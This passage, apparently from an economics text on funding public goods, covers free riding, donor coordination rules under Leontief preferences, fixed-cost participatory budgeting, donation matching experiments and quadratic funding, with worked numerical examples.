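| Households | Chance that the wall is worth its cost | Highest possible chance that it is worth its cost and goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
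| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 99% | 72% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 19% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | about 0.001% |

In the participation games described earlier, everyone knew what the project was worth to everyone else, and people free rode by staying out. Here, each household has a veto. If it refuses, no one gets the wall, so it gains nothing by staying out. But it can still free ride by understating what the wall is worth to it.

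The result depends on the cost rising with the size of the group. If a wall for a thousand households cost no more than a wall for ten, each household's share would fall below €60 as the group grew, and everyone would willingly pay it. The result also depends on some households valuing the wall at less than their share. It does not depend on uncertainty about whether the project is worthwhile. Mailath and Postlewaite give an example in which everyone knows the project is worthwhile and the probability of a yes still goes to zero.

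A government that could tax people would not have this problem. In a town of a thousand households, it wouldn't need to ask people what the wall was worth to them, because the average would almost certainly be close to €130. It could charge each household €80 and build the wall. About half the households would be €20 worse off, and any one of them could have stopped the project under a voluntary scheme.

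Economists have questioned the assumption of independence more than any other. Neighbours on the same river probably have similar views of a flood wall, so a mechanism could check each household's statement against the others. In theory, if people don't mind risk, even slight correlation lets a mechanism obtain almost the whole truth at almost no cost. Each household's payment becomes partly a bet on what its neighbours will say, with odds that are fair only to households that state their own value honestly. When the correlation is weak, the stakes have to be very large, so a household could end up owing far more than the wall is worth to it.

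## Does the conflict disappear when donors want a balance across charities?

If Anna accepts the library and the park, then under approval preferences she is as happy with €200 for the park as with €100 for each, so the two projects are *substitutes* for her. That is reasonable if she only wants somewhere to spend her afternoons. But a donor who supports an animal shelter and a hospital probably wouldn't be happy if the shelter got everything.

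*Coordinating Charitable Donations with Leontief Preferences* (Felix Brandt, Matthias Greger, Erel Segal-Halevi and Warut Suksompong, *Journal of Economic Theory*, December 2025) treats charities as *complements*, which are valuable to a donor only in combination. Its examples include protecting animals and providing healthcare, or a city's spending on security and transport. Under this assumption, donors who each look after only their own charities reach an efficient distribution, and no donor can gain by lying about her preferences. But a donor who would rather keep her money can still free ride.

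### Only the worst-funded charity counts

Each donor *i* gives every charity x she supports a weight vᵢ(x), which says how much she wants it to have relative to the others. Her utility is the smallest weighted amount that any of them receives:

uᵢ(δ) = min δ(x) / vᵢ(x), taken over the charities she supports.

Economists call this *Leontief utility*, after Wassily Leontief. If all her weights are 1, her utility is the amount her worst-funded charity receives. If the hospital has a weight of 2 and the shelter a weight of 1, giving $200 to the hospital and $100 to the shelter yields her a utility of 100, and more money for only one of them would not increase it.

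In an example from Brandt and his co-authors, one donor has $900 and supports charities A, B and C, while another has $100 and supports C and D. All weights are 1.

| How the $1,000 is divided | A | B | C | D | First donor's utility | Second donor's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each donor splits her own money equally | 300 | 300 | 350 | 50 | 300 | 50 |
| A central fund splits everything equally | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
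| Equilibrium distribution rule | 300 | 300 | 300 | 100 | 300 | 100 |

When the donors act separately, the second donor gives $50 to C, which already has plenty. She could double her utility by giving that money to D instead. The central fund suits her very well, but it spends at least $150 of the first donor's money on D, which the first donor doesn't support. The first donor could reach a utility of 300 without the fund, so she would leave it.

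The last row shows an *equilibrium distribution*, which can be split into individual contributions so that no donor would gain by redirecting her own while the others stay the same. Here the first donor gives $300 to each of A, B and C, and the second gives $100 to D. The *equilibrium distribution rule* always chooses such a distribution.

In another example, ten donors all support research on a common disease. Each also supports research on a rare disease that none of the others care about. Suppose each donor has $30 and wants the common disease to get twice as much as her rare one. If they all divide their own money in that ratio, the common disease gets $200 and each rare disease gets $10, for a utility of 10 each. The rule gives $50 to the common disease and $25 to each rare one, which raises everyone's utility to 25. Each donor now pays only $5 towards the common disease. They can't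 all do better, because raising everyone's utility by one unit costs $12 ($2 for the common disease and $1 for each rare one), and they have $300.

### Why selfish choices aren't wasteful here

A charity is *critical* for a donor if it has the least money relative to her weight for it, and so determines her utility. If charities tie, several can be critical for the same donor. In equilibrium, each donor gives only to charities that are critical for her, because otherwise she could gain by moving a little money from the other charities to the critical ones.

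This division is efficient because any other division of the same pool gives less to at least one funded charity. That charity is critical for any donor who was paying for it, so that donor is worse off. No change can therefore help one donor without hurting another. Likewise, if a group of donors redirects its money together, at least one charity gets less from the group, and any member who was paying for that charity is worse off.

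This didn't work for Anna and Bruno when they could fund a shelter, a hospice or a food bank, because enough money for the shelter could compensate Anna for any loss at the food bank. With Leontief utility, a surplus at one charity can't make up for a shortfall at another.

The equilibrium distribution also maximises the Nash product, just as the Nash product rule does for substitutes. To see why, take an equilibrium δ\* in which donor *i* gives δ\*ᵢ(x) to charity x, and compare it with any other distribution δ. Her utility from δ is at most δ(x) / vᵢ(x) for every charity she supports. Applying this limit to each part of her contribution and adding up over all donors gives

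Σᵢ Cᵢ log uᵢ(δ) ≤ Σₓ δ\*(x) log δ(x) − K,

where K depends only on δ\* and the weights. The right-hand side is highest when δ equals δ\*, because the best way to divide a fixed pool under a weighted sum of logarithms is in proportion to the weights. At δ\* the two sides are equal, since each donor pays only for her critical charities. No distribution can therefore beat δ\*, and one that matched it would have to be δ\* itself. It follows that there is never more than one equilibrium.

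At least one equilibrium also always exists. Some distribution must maximise the Nash product, and its first-order conditions assign a multiplier to each constraint uᵢ ≤ δ(x) / vᵢ(x). The multiplier is zero unless the charity is critical for that donor. Multiplying a donor's multipliers by her utility gives payments that add up to her contribution and go only to her critical charities, as an equilibrium requires.

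The result is also the only Lindahl equilibrium. In the ten-donor example, each donor pays 10 cents for each dollar that goes to the common disease and a full dollar for each dollar that goes to her rare one. A unit of utility then costs her $1.20, so her $30 buys 25 units.

When all weights are equal, Brandt explains, the rule picks the decomposable distribution that makes the smallest amount any charity gets as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. The plain version of this egalitarian rule drove contributors away by spending their money on projects they rejected, but here each donor's money goes only to her own charities. In the first example, D gets only $100 because only the second donor supports it.

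### Lying doesn't pay, even for groups

With approval preferences, no rule can always be efficient, strategyproof and of some benefit to every donor. The equilibrium distribution rule has all three properties when donors have Leontief utility. It is even *group-strategyproof*, meaning that no group of donors can misstate their preferences so that at least one member gains and none loses.

Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2023), in *Balanced Donor Coordination*, use an example with four donors and three causes.

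| Donor | Pays | Weights for shelter, nature and healthcare | Gives to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 | 0, 1, 0 | nature |
| 2 | $100 | 1, 2, 1 | shelter $50, healthcare $50 |
| 3 | $100 | 2, 1, 0 | shelter |
| 4 | $100 | 1, 2, 1 | healthcare |

Shelter and healthcare get $150 each, nature gets $300, and donor 2 has a utility of 150. If she claims to care only about shelter, her whole $100 goes there, leaving shelter with $200 and healthcare with $100. Her true utility then falls to 100 because it now depends on healthcare's funding.

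The general proof is short. Suppose a group does gain from a lie, and count everyone who doesn't lose from it as a member.

1. Every charity that was critical for a member must have at least as much money as before, and at least one must have more.
2. The members can't have supplied the extra money, because all of theirs was already going to these charities. Some outsider must be giving more to one of them.
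3. The outsider gives only to charities that are critical for her, so this charity now sets her utility. It has at least as much as before, so she hasn't lost.
4. She should then have counted as a member, which is a contradiction.

Greger also proves that, for Leontief utility, this is the only group-strategyproof rule that responds continuously to changes in donors' reports and always produces an outcome in the core.

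The rule also avoids some odd effects of the Nash product rule for substitutes. No charity gets less when a donor gives it more weight or when any donor pays more, so one donor's extra money never hurts another donor. If donor 3 pays $200 instead of $100, shelter rises to $200, nature to about $333 and healthcare to about $167.

### Reaching the equilibrium by taking turns

People who give regularly, for example from a monthly charity budget, can reach the same result by taking turns, without an organiser and without telling anyone their preferences. On her turn, each donor looks at what the others last gave and puts her money where it raises her utility most, which means topping up her worst-funded charities.

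Suppose Anna and Bruno each have €100 to give per turn. She wants equal amounts for the library and the park, and he wants equal amounts for the park and the gym. The totals count only each person's latest gift.

| Turn | Gift | Library | Park | Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna: library 50, park 50 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 0 |
| 2 | Bruno: park 25, gym 75 | 50.00 | 75.00 | 75.00 |
| 3 | Anna: library 62.50, park 37.50 | 62.50 | 62.50 | 75.00 |
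| 4 | Bruno: park 31.25, gym 68.75 | 62.50 | 68.75 | 68.75 |
| 5 | Anna: library 65.63, park 34.38 | 65.63 | 65.63 | 68.75 |
| Limit | | 66.67 | 66.67 | 66.67 |

Giving all €200 to the park, the efficient choice under approval preferences, would now leave both of them with a utility of zero.

Brandt reports that this process always converges to the equilibrium distribution. We would expect this when weights are equal, because each revision moves money from better-funded charities to worse-funded ones. That lowers the sum of the squares of the totals, so the totals can't return to earlier values. If a donor's preferences or budget change along the way, the totals start moving towards the new equilibrium.

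When donors want a balance across charities, they reach an efficient distribution by offsetting one another's gifts, so they have to see what others give. But this offsetting, which GiveWell tried to prevent, also reduces what each donor gets for her own money.

### What an extra dollar buys

A donor who contributes more always ends up strictly better off under the equilibrium distribution rule. Greger puts a number on this. If the pool is C and she adds Z, her utility grows by a factor of at least

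(C + Z) / C.

A payment that enlarges the pool by 1% therefore raises her utility by at least 1%. Contribution incentive-compatibility would require a unit of utility for every dollar, and the rule falls far short of that. In the $1,000 example, the first donor's utility would be zero if she didn't contribute, because A and B would get nothing. Her $900 raises it to 300.

Part of this shortfall arises because utility and money are measured in different units. She supports three charities, and each unit of utility requires a dollar for each of them, so 300 units correspond to $900 of balanced funding. But some dollars add less than a third of a unit.

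| The first donor's payment | Utility gained per dollar |
|---|---|
| First $100 | 0.50 |
| Next $200 | 0.25 |
| Last $600 | 0.33 |

Before the first donor gives anything, the second donor splits her $100 evenly between C and D. The first donor's early dollars can all go to A and B, because C already has $50. After that, the first donor has to help pay for C as well, and as she does, the second donor moves money from C to D. In this range, each dollar the first donor gives brings her only 75 cents' worth of balanced funding. Once the second donor has no money left in C to move, the first donor gets full value again.

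The losses are much larger among the ten donors. If one stays out, the other nine put $49.09 into the common disease. She can then raise her utility to 24.55 by giving $24.55 to her rare disease. Giving her other $5.45 adds only 0.45 more, or about 0.08 per dollar, because the others respond by moving money from the common disease to their own rare ones. This is exactly Greger's lower bound, so in general the rule can't guarantee more. With a hundred such donors, the last dollars would add less than 0.01 each.

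A donor with a worthwhile use for $5.45 would keep it. Even a donor determined to give away all $30 could do better by waiting until the other nine have committed their money. She would then give $26.36 to her rare-disease charity and $3.64 to the common-disease one, for a utility of 26.36 instead of 25. When donors have approval preferences, waiting gives no such advantage under the Nash product rule. Under the equilibrium distribution rule, the advantage would last only until the others could revise their gifts.

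The theory doesn't address whether donors would rather keep their money, because it assumes, as Greger states, that they have already set aside the amounts they want to give. If they haven't, wanting balance doesn't prevent free riding. When everyone supports the same single charity, for example, each donor's Leontief utility is just the amount that charity receives, so each would rather let the others pay, as in the courtyard garden.

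### Do donors want balance this much?

Greger argues for the assumption using an example in which four friends have €600 to give. The first has €200 and supports only project a. The second has €200 and the third has €100, and both support a and b. The fourth has €100 and supports a and c. If the projects are substitutes, the only efficient choice is to put all €600 into a. Greger finds this sensible if the projects are places where the friends could meet, but not if they are charities. In that case, he argues, three of the four also support a charity that gets nothing, and they would willingly move money to it.

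That objection is convincing, but it shows only that donors care somewhat about balance. The equilibrium distribution rule with equal weights would give €250 each to a and b and €100 to c, so the same lists of supported projects produce a very different division. An organiser would have to know which assumption fits the donors, and for many donors neither would fit. Someone who supports two malaria charities and an animal shelter might be happy for one malaria charity to get all the malaria money, but unhappy if the shelter got nothing.

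Leontief utility is also an extreme form of wanting balance. In the $1,000 example, the second donor's utility is 100 whether C gets $300 or $100, so she wouldn't mind if a charity she supports lost two-thirds of its money. A donor who supports ten charities has a utility of zero if one of them gets nothing, however much the other nine get.

A milder alternative is *Cobb–Douglas utility*, which raises each amount to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, instead of taking the smallest amount. More money for any supported charity then always helps, but it helps most where there is little. Greger shows that the equilibrium distributions are the same as with Leontief utility, because a donor still does best by giving to whichever charity has the least money relative to its weight. With all weights equal to 1, the two donors again split their $1,000 into $300, $300, $300 and $100.

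This time the result is inefficient. Giving $296 each to A and B, $310 to C and $98 to D raises the first donor's product from 27 million to about 27.2 million and the second donor's from 30,000 to 30,380. Both donors would like C, the charity they share, to get a little more, but neither has a reason to pay for it alone.

Truthful reporting also stops being the best strategy. If Anna and Bruno report truthfully, the library, the park and the gym get €66.67 each, and Anna's product is about 4,444. If she claims to support only the library, her whole €100 goes there, and Bruno splits his money between the park and the gym. Her product rises to 5,000, while his falls from about 4,444 to 2,500. With Leontief utility, the same lie would cut her utility from 66.67 to 50.

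Brandt describes the same pattern for a wide class of utilities in which each extra dollar to a charity is worth less than the one before. The equilibrium is still unique, and donors who take turns still reach it, but efficiency and strategyproofness no longer hold.

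## What changes when projects have fixed costs?

A charity that receives half the money it hoped for can usually do about half as much, but a town can't build a bridge, and housemates can't buy a fridge, unless they raise the full cost. Any money they raise beyond that is left over. A group therefore has to decide both which projects to buy and how much each person pays, which may be less than she offered.

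Contribution incentive-compatibility doesn't work for projects with fixed costs, because no mechanism can make each euro contributed add a euro's worth of value. Suppose a fridge costs €300 and two housemates have offered €100 each. The third housemate's first €99 buys nothing, and her hundredth euro buys the whole fridge. But if the group refunds her when it can't afford the fridge, offering only €99 costs her nothing. The conditions for fixed-cost projects therefore compare what a contributor finally pays with what she gets.

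### What can a contributor ask for?

Aziz and Ganguly (2021), in *Participatory Funding Coordination*, let each person state the most she is willing to pay and which projects she accepts. Her utility is the total cost of the funded projects she accepts. They define three conditions:

- **Minimal return:** nobody pays more than her utility.
- **Implementability:** the payments can be split so that each person's money goes only to projects she accepts. This is decomposability for fixed-cost projects.
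- **Individual rationality:** everyone's utility is at least as high as she could achieve by spending her own budget alone.

In one of their examples, with names and items added, Anna and Bruno each have €100 and want only a dryer, which costs €100. Carla has €20 and wants only a games console, which costs €120.

| They buy | Anna, Bruno and Carla pay | Minimal return | Implementability | Individual rationality |
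|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €0, €0, €0 | yes | yes | no |
| Dryer | €50, €50, €0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Dryer | €40, €40, €20 | no | no | yes |
| Dryer and console | €100, €100, €20 | yes | no | yes |

Buying nothing is not individually rational because Anna could buy the dryer herself. Making Carla pay €20 towards the dryer is individually rational because she can't afford anything alone, but she gets nothing for her money. Implementability implies minimal return, because if a person's money goes only to projects she accepts, at least that much is spent on those projects.

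The utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash product rules all buy both items, so Anna and Bruno together pay €100 towards a console that neither wants. Minimal return allows this because each still gets a €100 dryer for €100, although €50 each would have bought it. Brandl and colleagues proved that the Nash product rule never spends people's money this way when projects can absorb any amount.

None of the three rules guarantees minimal return either. Suppose Anna has €250 and wants only a €200 sofa, while Bruno has €50 and wants only a €100 lamp. Their combined €300 exactly covers both items, so all three rules buy both, and Anna pays €250 for a sofa she could have bought for €200. This is individually rational because the condition does not count the €50 she would have kept. Aziz and Ganguly have in mind donors who want their money to do as much good as possible, not to keep it, but even such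 a donor could have given the €50 to something else.

The rules can also violate individual rationality, as in this variant of another example in the paper. Anna has €200 and accepts both the sofa and the lamp. Bruno and Carla have €40 each and accept only the lamp. The three can't afford both items, and all three rules choose the lamp, which gives everyone a utility of 100. Anna could have had a utility of 200 by buying the sofa herself.

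One remedy is to apply each rule only to outcomes that satisfy minimal return or implementability. This guarantees the chosen condition but not individual rationality, since it still allows buying the lamp, which is implementable. Aziz and Ganguly prove that some outcome always satisfies all three conditions. One such outcome comes from letting each person choose the best set of projects she can afford alone, then refunding the surplus when several people have paid for the same project. But finding even one person's best set is NP-hard.

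Requiring implementability can also be wasteful. In another example, five people have €14 between them. The best implementable choice costs €14 and gives them utilities of 4, 7, 7, 7 and 3. A different pair of projects, also costing €14, would give everyone 7. This pair isn't implementable because one of the projects costs €7 and its three supporters have only €6, so someone else would have to pay €1 towards a project she doesn't accept. She would still get a utility of 7 while contributing at most €5.

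Aziz and Ganguly also simulated share houses with three to six people and crowdfunding campaigns with 20 to 50 donors. Requiring minimal return reduced average welfare considerably, and adding implementability reduced it only slightly more. The losses were smaller in the crowdfunding campaigns. An organiser who already insists on minimal return may therefore lose little average welfare by also promising not to spend people's money on projects they reject.

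Getting people to report honestly which projects they accept is harder with fixed costs than with divisible projects, where the utilitarian rule is strategyproof. Suppose projects X, Y and Z cost €10, €4 and €9. Anna has €10 and accepts all three, while Bruno and Carla have €9 between them and accept only Y and Z. The utilitarian rule funds Y and Z, for a total utility of 39. If Anna hides that she accepts Y, the rule funds X and Z instead, and her utility rises from 13 to 19.

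### When people value the money they keep

*Coordinating Monetary Contributions in Participatory Budgeting* (Aziz, Gujar and colleagues, 2022) studies people who do want to keep their money. Each person's utility is the monetary value she places on the funded projects minus what she pays. The paper requires that nobody pay more than the funded projects are worth to her. It calls this condition "weak participation", which is minimal return with values measured in money. The condition of the same name used for divisible projects is different because it ignores payments.

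A group can fund a set of projects under this requirement exactly when the cost is no more than

Σᵢ min(budget of *i*, value of the set to *i*).

For example, three towns have budgets of €2 million, €3 million and €1 million. A concert hall costs €5 million and is worth €2 million, €1 million and €4 million to them. The formula gives 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the towns can't build the hall without making the second town worse off, even though its total value to them is €2 million more than its cost. A shelter and a pool together cost €6 million and are worth €3 million, €4 million and €4 million to the towns. The formula gives 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so they can build both.

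If the only aim is to maximise total value minus cost, a fast algorithm can get within 1% of the best result, or within any other chosen margin. If minimal return is also required, then even with two people, no fast algorithm can guarantee a thousandth of the best result unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

A project may depend on money from people who don't want the project. In an example adapted from the paper, Anna has €200 and Bruno has nothing.

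| Project | Cost | Worth to Anna | Worth to Bruno |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €100 | €0 | €100,000 |
| 2 | €200 | €2,000 | €0 |
| 3 | €100 | €190 | €2,000 |
| 4 | €100 | €200 | €0 |

Bruno values project 1 very highly, but only Anna can pay for it. She can avoid a loss only if the group also funds project 4. The two projects cost €200 together, and project 4 alone is worth €200 to her. Project 3 looks much better than project 4, but its value to Anna is €10 less than the combined cost of projects 1 and 3.

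An algorithm that guarantees any fixed fraction of the best result therefore has to find the projects that free up the most money for others, which is hard even with one payer. Suppose Anna has €15 and can choose among five projects worth €8, €7, €6, €5 and €4 to her, each costing half its value. If she funds the first two, they are worth €15 and cost €7.50, so she can pay another €7.50 towards a project for Bruno. Any set worth more or less than €15 frees up less. She therefore needs projects worth exactly half of the €30 total, and finding them is the *partition problem*, which is NP-complete. If Bruno's project costs €7.50 and is valuable enough, the algorithm must solve this problem to find out whether the group can afford it.

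A computer can solve the partition problem quickly when the amounts are small whole numbers, so the two-person result matters less for ordinary sums of money. But Aziz, Gujar and colleagues prove the impossibility for larger groups when all projects cost the same, and that proof doesn't require large budgets.

The problem becomes easy if people care only about how many projects go ahead, as they might with identical benches. The best way to fund any given number of projects is then to choose the cheapest ones, so a computer only has to check each possible number of projects. A good approximation is also possible when each person wants one particular package of projects and any two packages either share no projects or one contains the other.

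### How well does a simple method do?

A simple *greedy* method ranks projects by net value per euro of cost, then goes down the list and adds each project that the group can afford without violating minimal return. Aziz, Gujar and colleagues tested it on data from 163 real participatory budgeting elections with up to 20 projects each. It achieved more than 98% of the best possible result in half of the elections and more than 75% in nine out of ten. They also generated cases with five or ten projects and between 10 and 1,600 people. The method achieved the best possible result in at least half of these cases for every type of preference they tried, and at least 70% of it in nine out of ten.

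The voters in the real elections weren't spending their own money. The experiment divided each election's budget equally among them and turned their approvals into money values, scaled so that all the projects together were worth exactly what they cost. Real contributors have unequal budgets, and some care far more than others. The greedy method can fail badly under those conditions. In Anna and Bruno's case, it funds projects 3 and 4, for a net value of €2,190 instead of €100,000.

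Minimal return also gives Anna little reason to stay in the group. The best result under that condition funds projects 1 and 4 and leaves her no better off than if she had kept her €200. On her own, she could fund project 2 and end up €1,800 better off. If the group had to match that, it could fund only project 2, and Bruno would get nothing.

### Adding donations to a public budget

A city could also let residents donate to projects in a participatory budgeting vote. *Participatory Budgeting with Donations and Diversity Constraints* (Chen, Lackner and Maly, 2022) shows that the obvious way to do this can hurt people who don't donate. In the paper's example, with names and items added, a city has €50,000 and three residents have rated each project.

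| Project | Cost | Anna | Bruno | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | €20,000 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Footbridge | €40,000 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Library | €30,000 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

The city chooses the playground and the library, the affordable set with the highest total rating, 18. Carla now offers €10,000 towards the footbridge. If the city subtracts her donation from the cost before choosing, it can afford the playground and the footbridge, which have a total rating of 19. Anna and Carla each gain a point, but Bruno's total falls from 7 to 6 because Carla's donation also redirects €30,000 of public money. Under all eight standard rules that Chen and colleagues examined, a donation can leave another resident worse off in this way.

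The city can prevent it by first choosing projects as if nobody had donated. It then picks the playground and the library, and Carla keeps her money. If she had pledged the €10,000 to the library instead, the city could have spent the money it saved on another project. The city could also look for the set with the highest total rating among those that leave nobody worse off than the original choice.

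Chen and colleagues compare these methods in an example with two voters and a budget of €5, where the second voter offers €1 towards a project that costs €3.

| Method | First voter's total rating | Donor's total rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the donation | 6 | 7 |
| Subtract it before choosing | 14 | 5 |
| Choose first, then spend the savings | 7 | 8 |
| Choose first, then find the best improvement that hurts nobody | 8 | 8 |

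Subtracting the donation first hurts the donor, because it makes room for a project that only the other voter wants. The last two methods ensure that nobody is worse off than if the city had banned donations, but a donor can still be worse off than if she alone had not given. Suppose a city would spend its whole €30,000 budget on a playground, and Bruno pledges €10,000 towards it. The city spends the €10,000 it saves on bike racks, which Anna wants. If Anna also gives €10,000 to the playground, the city has €20,000 to spare and may buy a more popular fountain instead of the bike racks.

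Chen and colleagues prove that this problem is almost unavoidable. It affects every rule that keeps funding projects until the remaining money can't cover another and that funds any project that enough people prefer to all others. The result holds for nearly any reasonable measure of voters' satisfaction with a set of projects.

### Donors who want something for their money

Cities already combine private and public money. *Participatory Budgeting with Donations* (Lazos, Markakis and Papasotiropoulos, 2025) describes votes in the Polish city of Gdynia in 2019 and 2021. One person partly paid for a cultural performance, and district councils used outside money to help fund workshops, children's games and pedestrian infrastructure.

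They object that choosing projects first and then spending the savings gives selfish donors little reason to give. If the city would have paid for the playground anyway, Anna's donation really pays for the fountain. They propose two rules that ask for donations only after the city has decided what it can buy with public money:

- **DA-Greedy** funds projects with public money in order of support per euro. It then goes through the remaining projects and funds each one whose supporters can cover the rest of the cost.
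- **DA-Pareto** starts with the best set that public money can buy. It then looks for the best set that makes some people better off and nobody worse off, and charges only those who gain.

Under both rules, people pay only if they get something they want, and nobody is worse off than if no one had donated. DA-Pareto must search every possible set of projects, so it is practical only when there are few projects. DA-Greedy is fast, but a larger donation can leave other people worse off. Suppose there is no public money, Anna offers up to €5 and Bruno up to €3. They fund two €4 projects that both support. If Anna raises her offer to €6, the rule may instead fund a €6 project that only she supports, which leaves Bruno with nothing. The guarantee still holds, because he would also have had nothing if no one had donated.

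A government can address the same worry by promising not to cut a service's funding when someone donates to it. *Fiscal Commitment and the Additionality of Philanthropy* (2026) models such promises for divisible services that share a public budget. Suppose ten equally important services share €100 million, and a donor gives €10 million to parks. If the government divides the new total equally, parks gain only €1 million. If it promises that parks will keep their original budget plus at least half of any gift, they gain €5 million. If it promises to pass on the whole gift, they gain €10 million. No other service loses money in any of these cases. For a bridge, a promise to pass on half of each gift helps the donor only if the bridge's total funding reaches its full price.

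## Which inducements bring free riders in?

On their own, the ten households on the street pay for one hour of light instead of ten. A scheme has to change how much a household gets for each euro it gives to bring in the rest of the money. A sponsor can add money to each gift, an entrepreneur can offer refunds and bonuses, or the households can make their gifts depend on one another's.

### A sponsor who matches each gift

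The most familiar inducement is a match, in which a sponsor adds a fixed amount for every euro that others give. New York City, for example, matched small gifts to candidates for city office at six to one, up to $175 (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018, *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*).

On the street, where an hour of light costs €100, a one-for-one match lets a household's euro buy two euros' worth of light, so the households keep giving until there are two hours. They still pay €100 between them, and the sponsor pays the other €100. To get ten hours, the sponsor would have to add €9 to every euro they give, or €900 in all.

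This pays for the street lighting but doesn't bring in the free riders, because the other households still cover the share of any household that commits to giving nothing. The sponsor also needs to know how many households benefit. A nine-to-one match is right for ten identical households, but it would fund far too much of a good that only one household wants.

### Do matches raise giving?

*Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) combines 137 estimates from 26 experimental papers on matches and rebates. It measures the response as an elasticity, the proportional change in giving divided by the proportional change in its price. With either a one-for-one match or a 50% rebate, a donor pays 50 cents for each euro the charity receives, so in theory the two should raise the same amount.

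In the experiments, matching raises the total that charities receive by more than rebates do. The average elasticity of that total with respect to the price of giving is −2.44 under matching and −0.73 under rebates. The matching figure overstates how much donors respond, because the total includes the match money. If donors ignored a one-for-one match and gave what they would have given anyway, the charity's income would still double while the price of giving halved, which is an elasticity of −2.

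Donors' own gifts are a better test of whether matching induces anyone to give. The regression by Clochard and colleagues implies that these gifts have an elasticity of about −0.36 under matching, so a one-for-one match would make them roughly 18% larger. This estimate may be too high, because less precise studies tend to report stronger responses. Correcting for that pattern roughly halves the average effect on donors' own gifts for matches and rebates combined. Results also vary so much that a new study could plausibly find that people give less of their own money.

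A more generous match may work no better than a smaller one. In an experiment published in 2007, Dean Karlan and John List wrote to more than 50,000 previous donors of a non-profit organisation. Offering a match raised both the share of people who gave and the revenue per letter, but adding two or three dollars to each dollar given worked no better than adding one. According to J-PAL's *Effect of Matching Ratios on Charitable Giving in the United States*, the effect came from states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, where revenue per letter rose by 55%. The match had little effect in the other states. A lower price of giving should have mattered in both groups of states, so some donors were probably responding to the message that came with the offer.

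A sponsor might get the same response by announcing a large gift with no conditions. Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul concluded from a 2011 field experiment that the charity would have done better with an unconditional gift. Stephan Meier found in 2007 that the benefit of a match can disappear once the match ends, because people then give less than before.

A match changes nothing if the sponsor will fill the rest of the charity's funding gap anyway, as *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching* points out. *Matching donation funds and the problem of illusory matching* suggests making the match real by finding a sponsor who is indifferent between two charities, so that small donors' gifts can determine which charity gets the sponsor's money. The match then changes how much each charity receives, although the sponsor still spends the same amount.

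### Making the match depend on how many people give

*Quadratic funding* sets a different match for each person. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed it with the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. If people give c₁, c₂, …, cₙ to a project, it receives

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

One hundred gifts of €1 yield €10,000, of which the sponsor pays €9,900, whereas a single gift of €100 yields only €100, with nothing from the sponsor. If the hundred supporters split into two equal groups with separate projects, each project gets €2,500, so the supporters have a strong reason to stay together.

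To see what an extra euro does, write S for the sum of the square roots. A small increase in cᵢ raises S at the rate 1/(2√cᵢ), and F = S² rises 2S times as fast as S. Each extra euro from person *i* therefore adds

S / √cᵢ

euros to the project. If Anna gives €1 and Bruno gives €100, S is 11 and the project gets €121. Another cent from Anna adds about 11 cents, and another cent from Bruno adds 1.1 cents. The rate is never below one, so as long as the sponsor pays the whole subsidy, nobody can do more for a project by giving to it directly.

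The efficiency result takes two more steps. Let vᵢ be the value to person *i* of the last euro the project receives. She keeps giving until another euro of her own brings her exactly one euro's worth, so vᵢ × S/√cᵢ = 1, or vᵢ = √cᵢ/S. Adding this up over everyone gives

v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)/S = 1.

The last euro spent is worth one euro in total to the beneficiaries, which is Samuelson's condition for the efficient amount. The sponsor doesn't need to know who benefits or by how much. Buterin and colleagues also considered replacing the square root and the square with other powers. Powers between one and two underfund projects with many small beneficiaries, and powers above two overfund projects in general.

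On the street, each household gives €10 and the lighting gets (10 × √10)² = €1,000. The sponsor pays €900, as it did under the nine-to-one match, but a household no longer gains by staying out. If one household refuses to take part, the other nine adjust by giving €11.11 each, and they get nine hours of light. The household that refused saves €10 but loses light worth €10.54.

That margin is small but positive for a group of any size. When k households take part, each pays €100/k, and the last to join gains €100 × ln(k/(k − 1)), which is always more than it pays. In the participation game, the same street ended up with one hour of light because a household had to pay €100 to join an efficient mechanism. With the sponsor paying 90% of the bill, all ten households would join.

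### Who pays the other 90%?

The efficiency result assumes that people ignore where the subsidy comes from, which is reasonable if a distant philanthropist pays. If the town instead taxes the ten households equally to cover it, each household counts a tenth of the subsidy as its own cost and gives less, and the street gets 5.3 hours instead of ten. Using an approximation for large groups, Buterin and colleagues find that giving stops when the last euro is still worth about two euros to the community. They expect a smaller problem when each project benefits only a small part of the population, because most taxpayers then have no say in its funding. But the households can't refuse to pay the tax, so the scheme is only partly voluntary.

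The result also measures benefits in money, so a rich person's willingness to pay counts for more than a poor person's. It requires that each project's value not depend on which others go ahead, and that people know enough about one another's gifts to settle into an equilibrium. Each extra dollar given to a project must also add less value than the one before. A bridge doesn't meet this condition because it is worth nothing when half-funded, so nobody will give to it unless she expects others to give too.

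No sponsor has unlimited money either. Buterin and colleagues suggest scaling the scheme down by paying a fraction α of the quadratic amount and 1 − α of the plain sum of the gifts:

F = α(√c₁ + … + √cₙ)² + (1 − α)(c₁ + … + cₙ).

| α | Hours of light on the street | Households pay in total | Sponsor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | €100 | €900 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | €100 | €450 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | €100 | €90 |
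| 0 | 1 | €100 | €0 |

In a large group, giving stops when the last euro is worth about 1/α euros to the group as a whole. Every project with many supporters is underfunded to about the same degree, so the sponsor's limited money still goes to roughly the right mix of projects. The sponsor can start with a low α and raise it as more money comes in.

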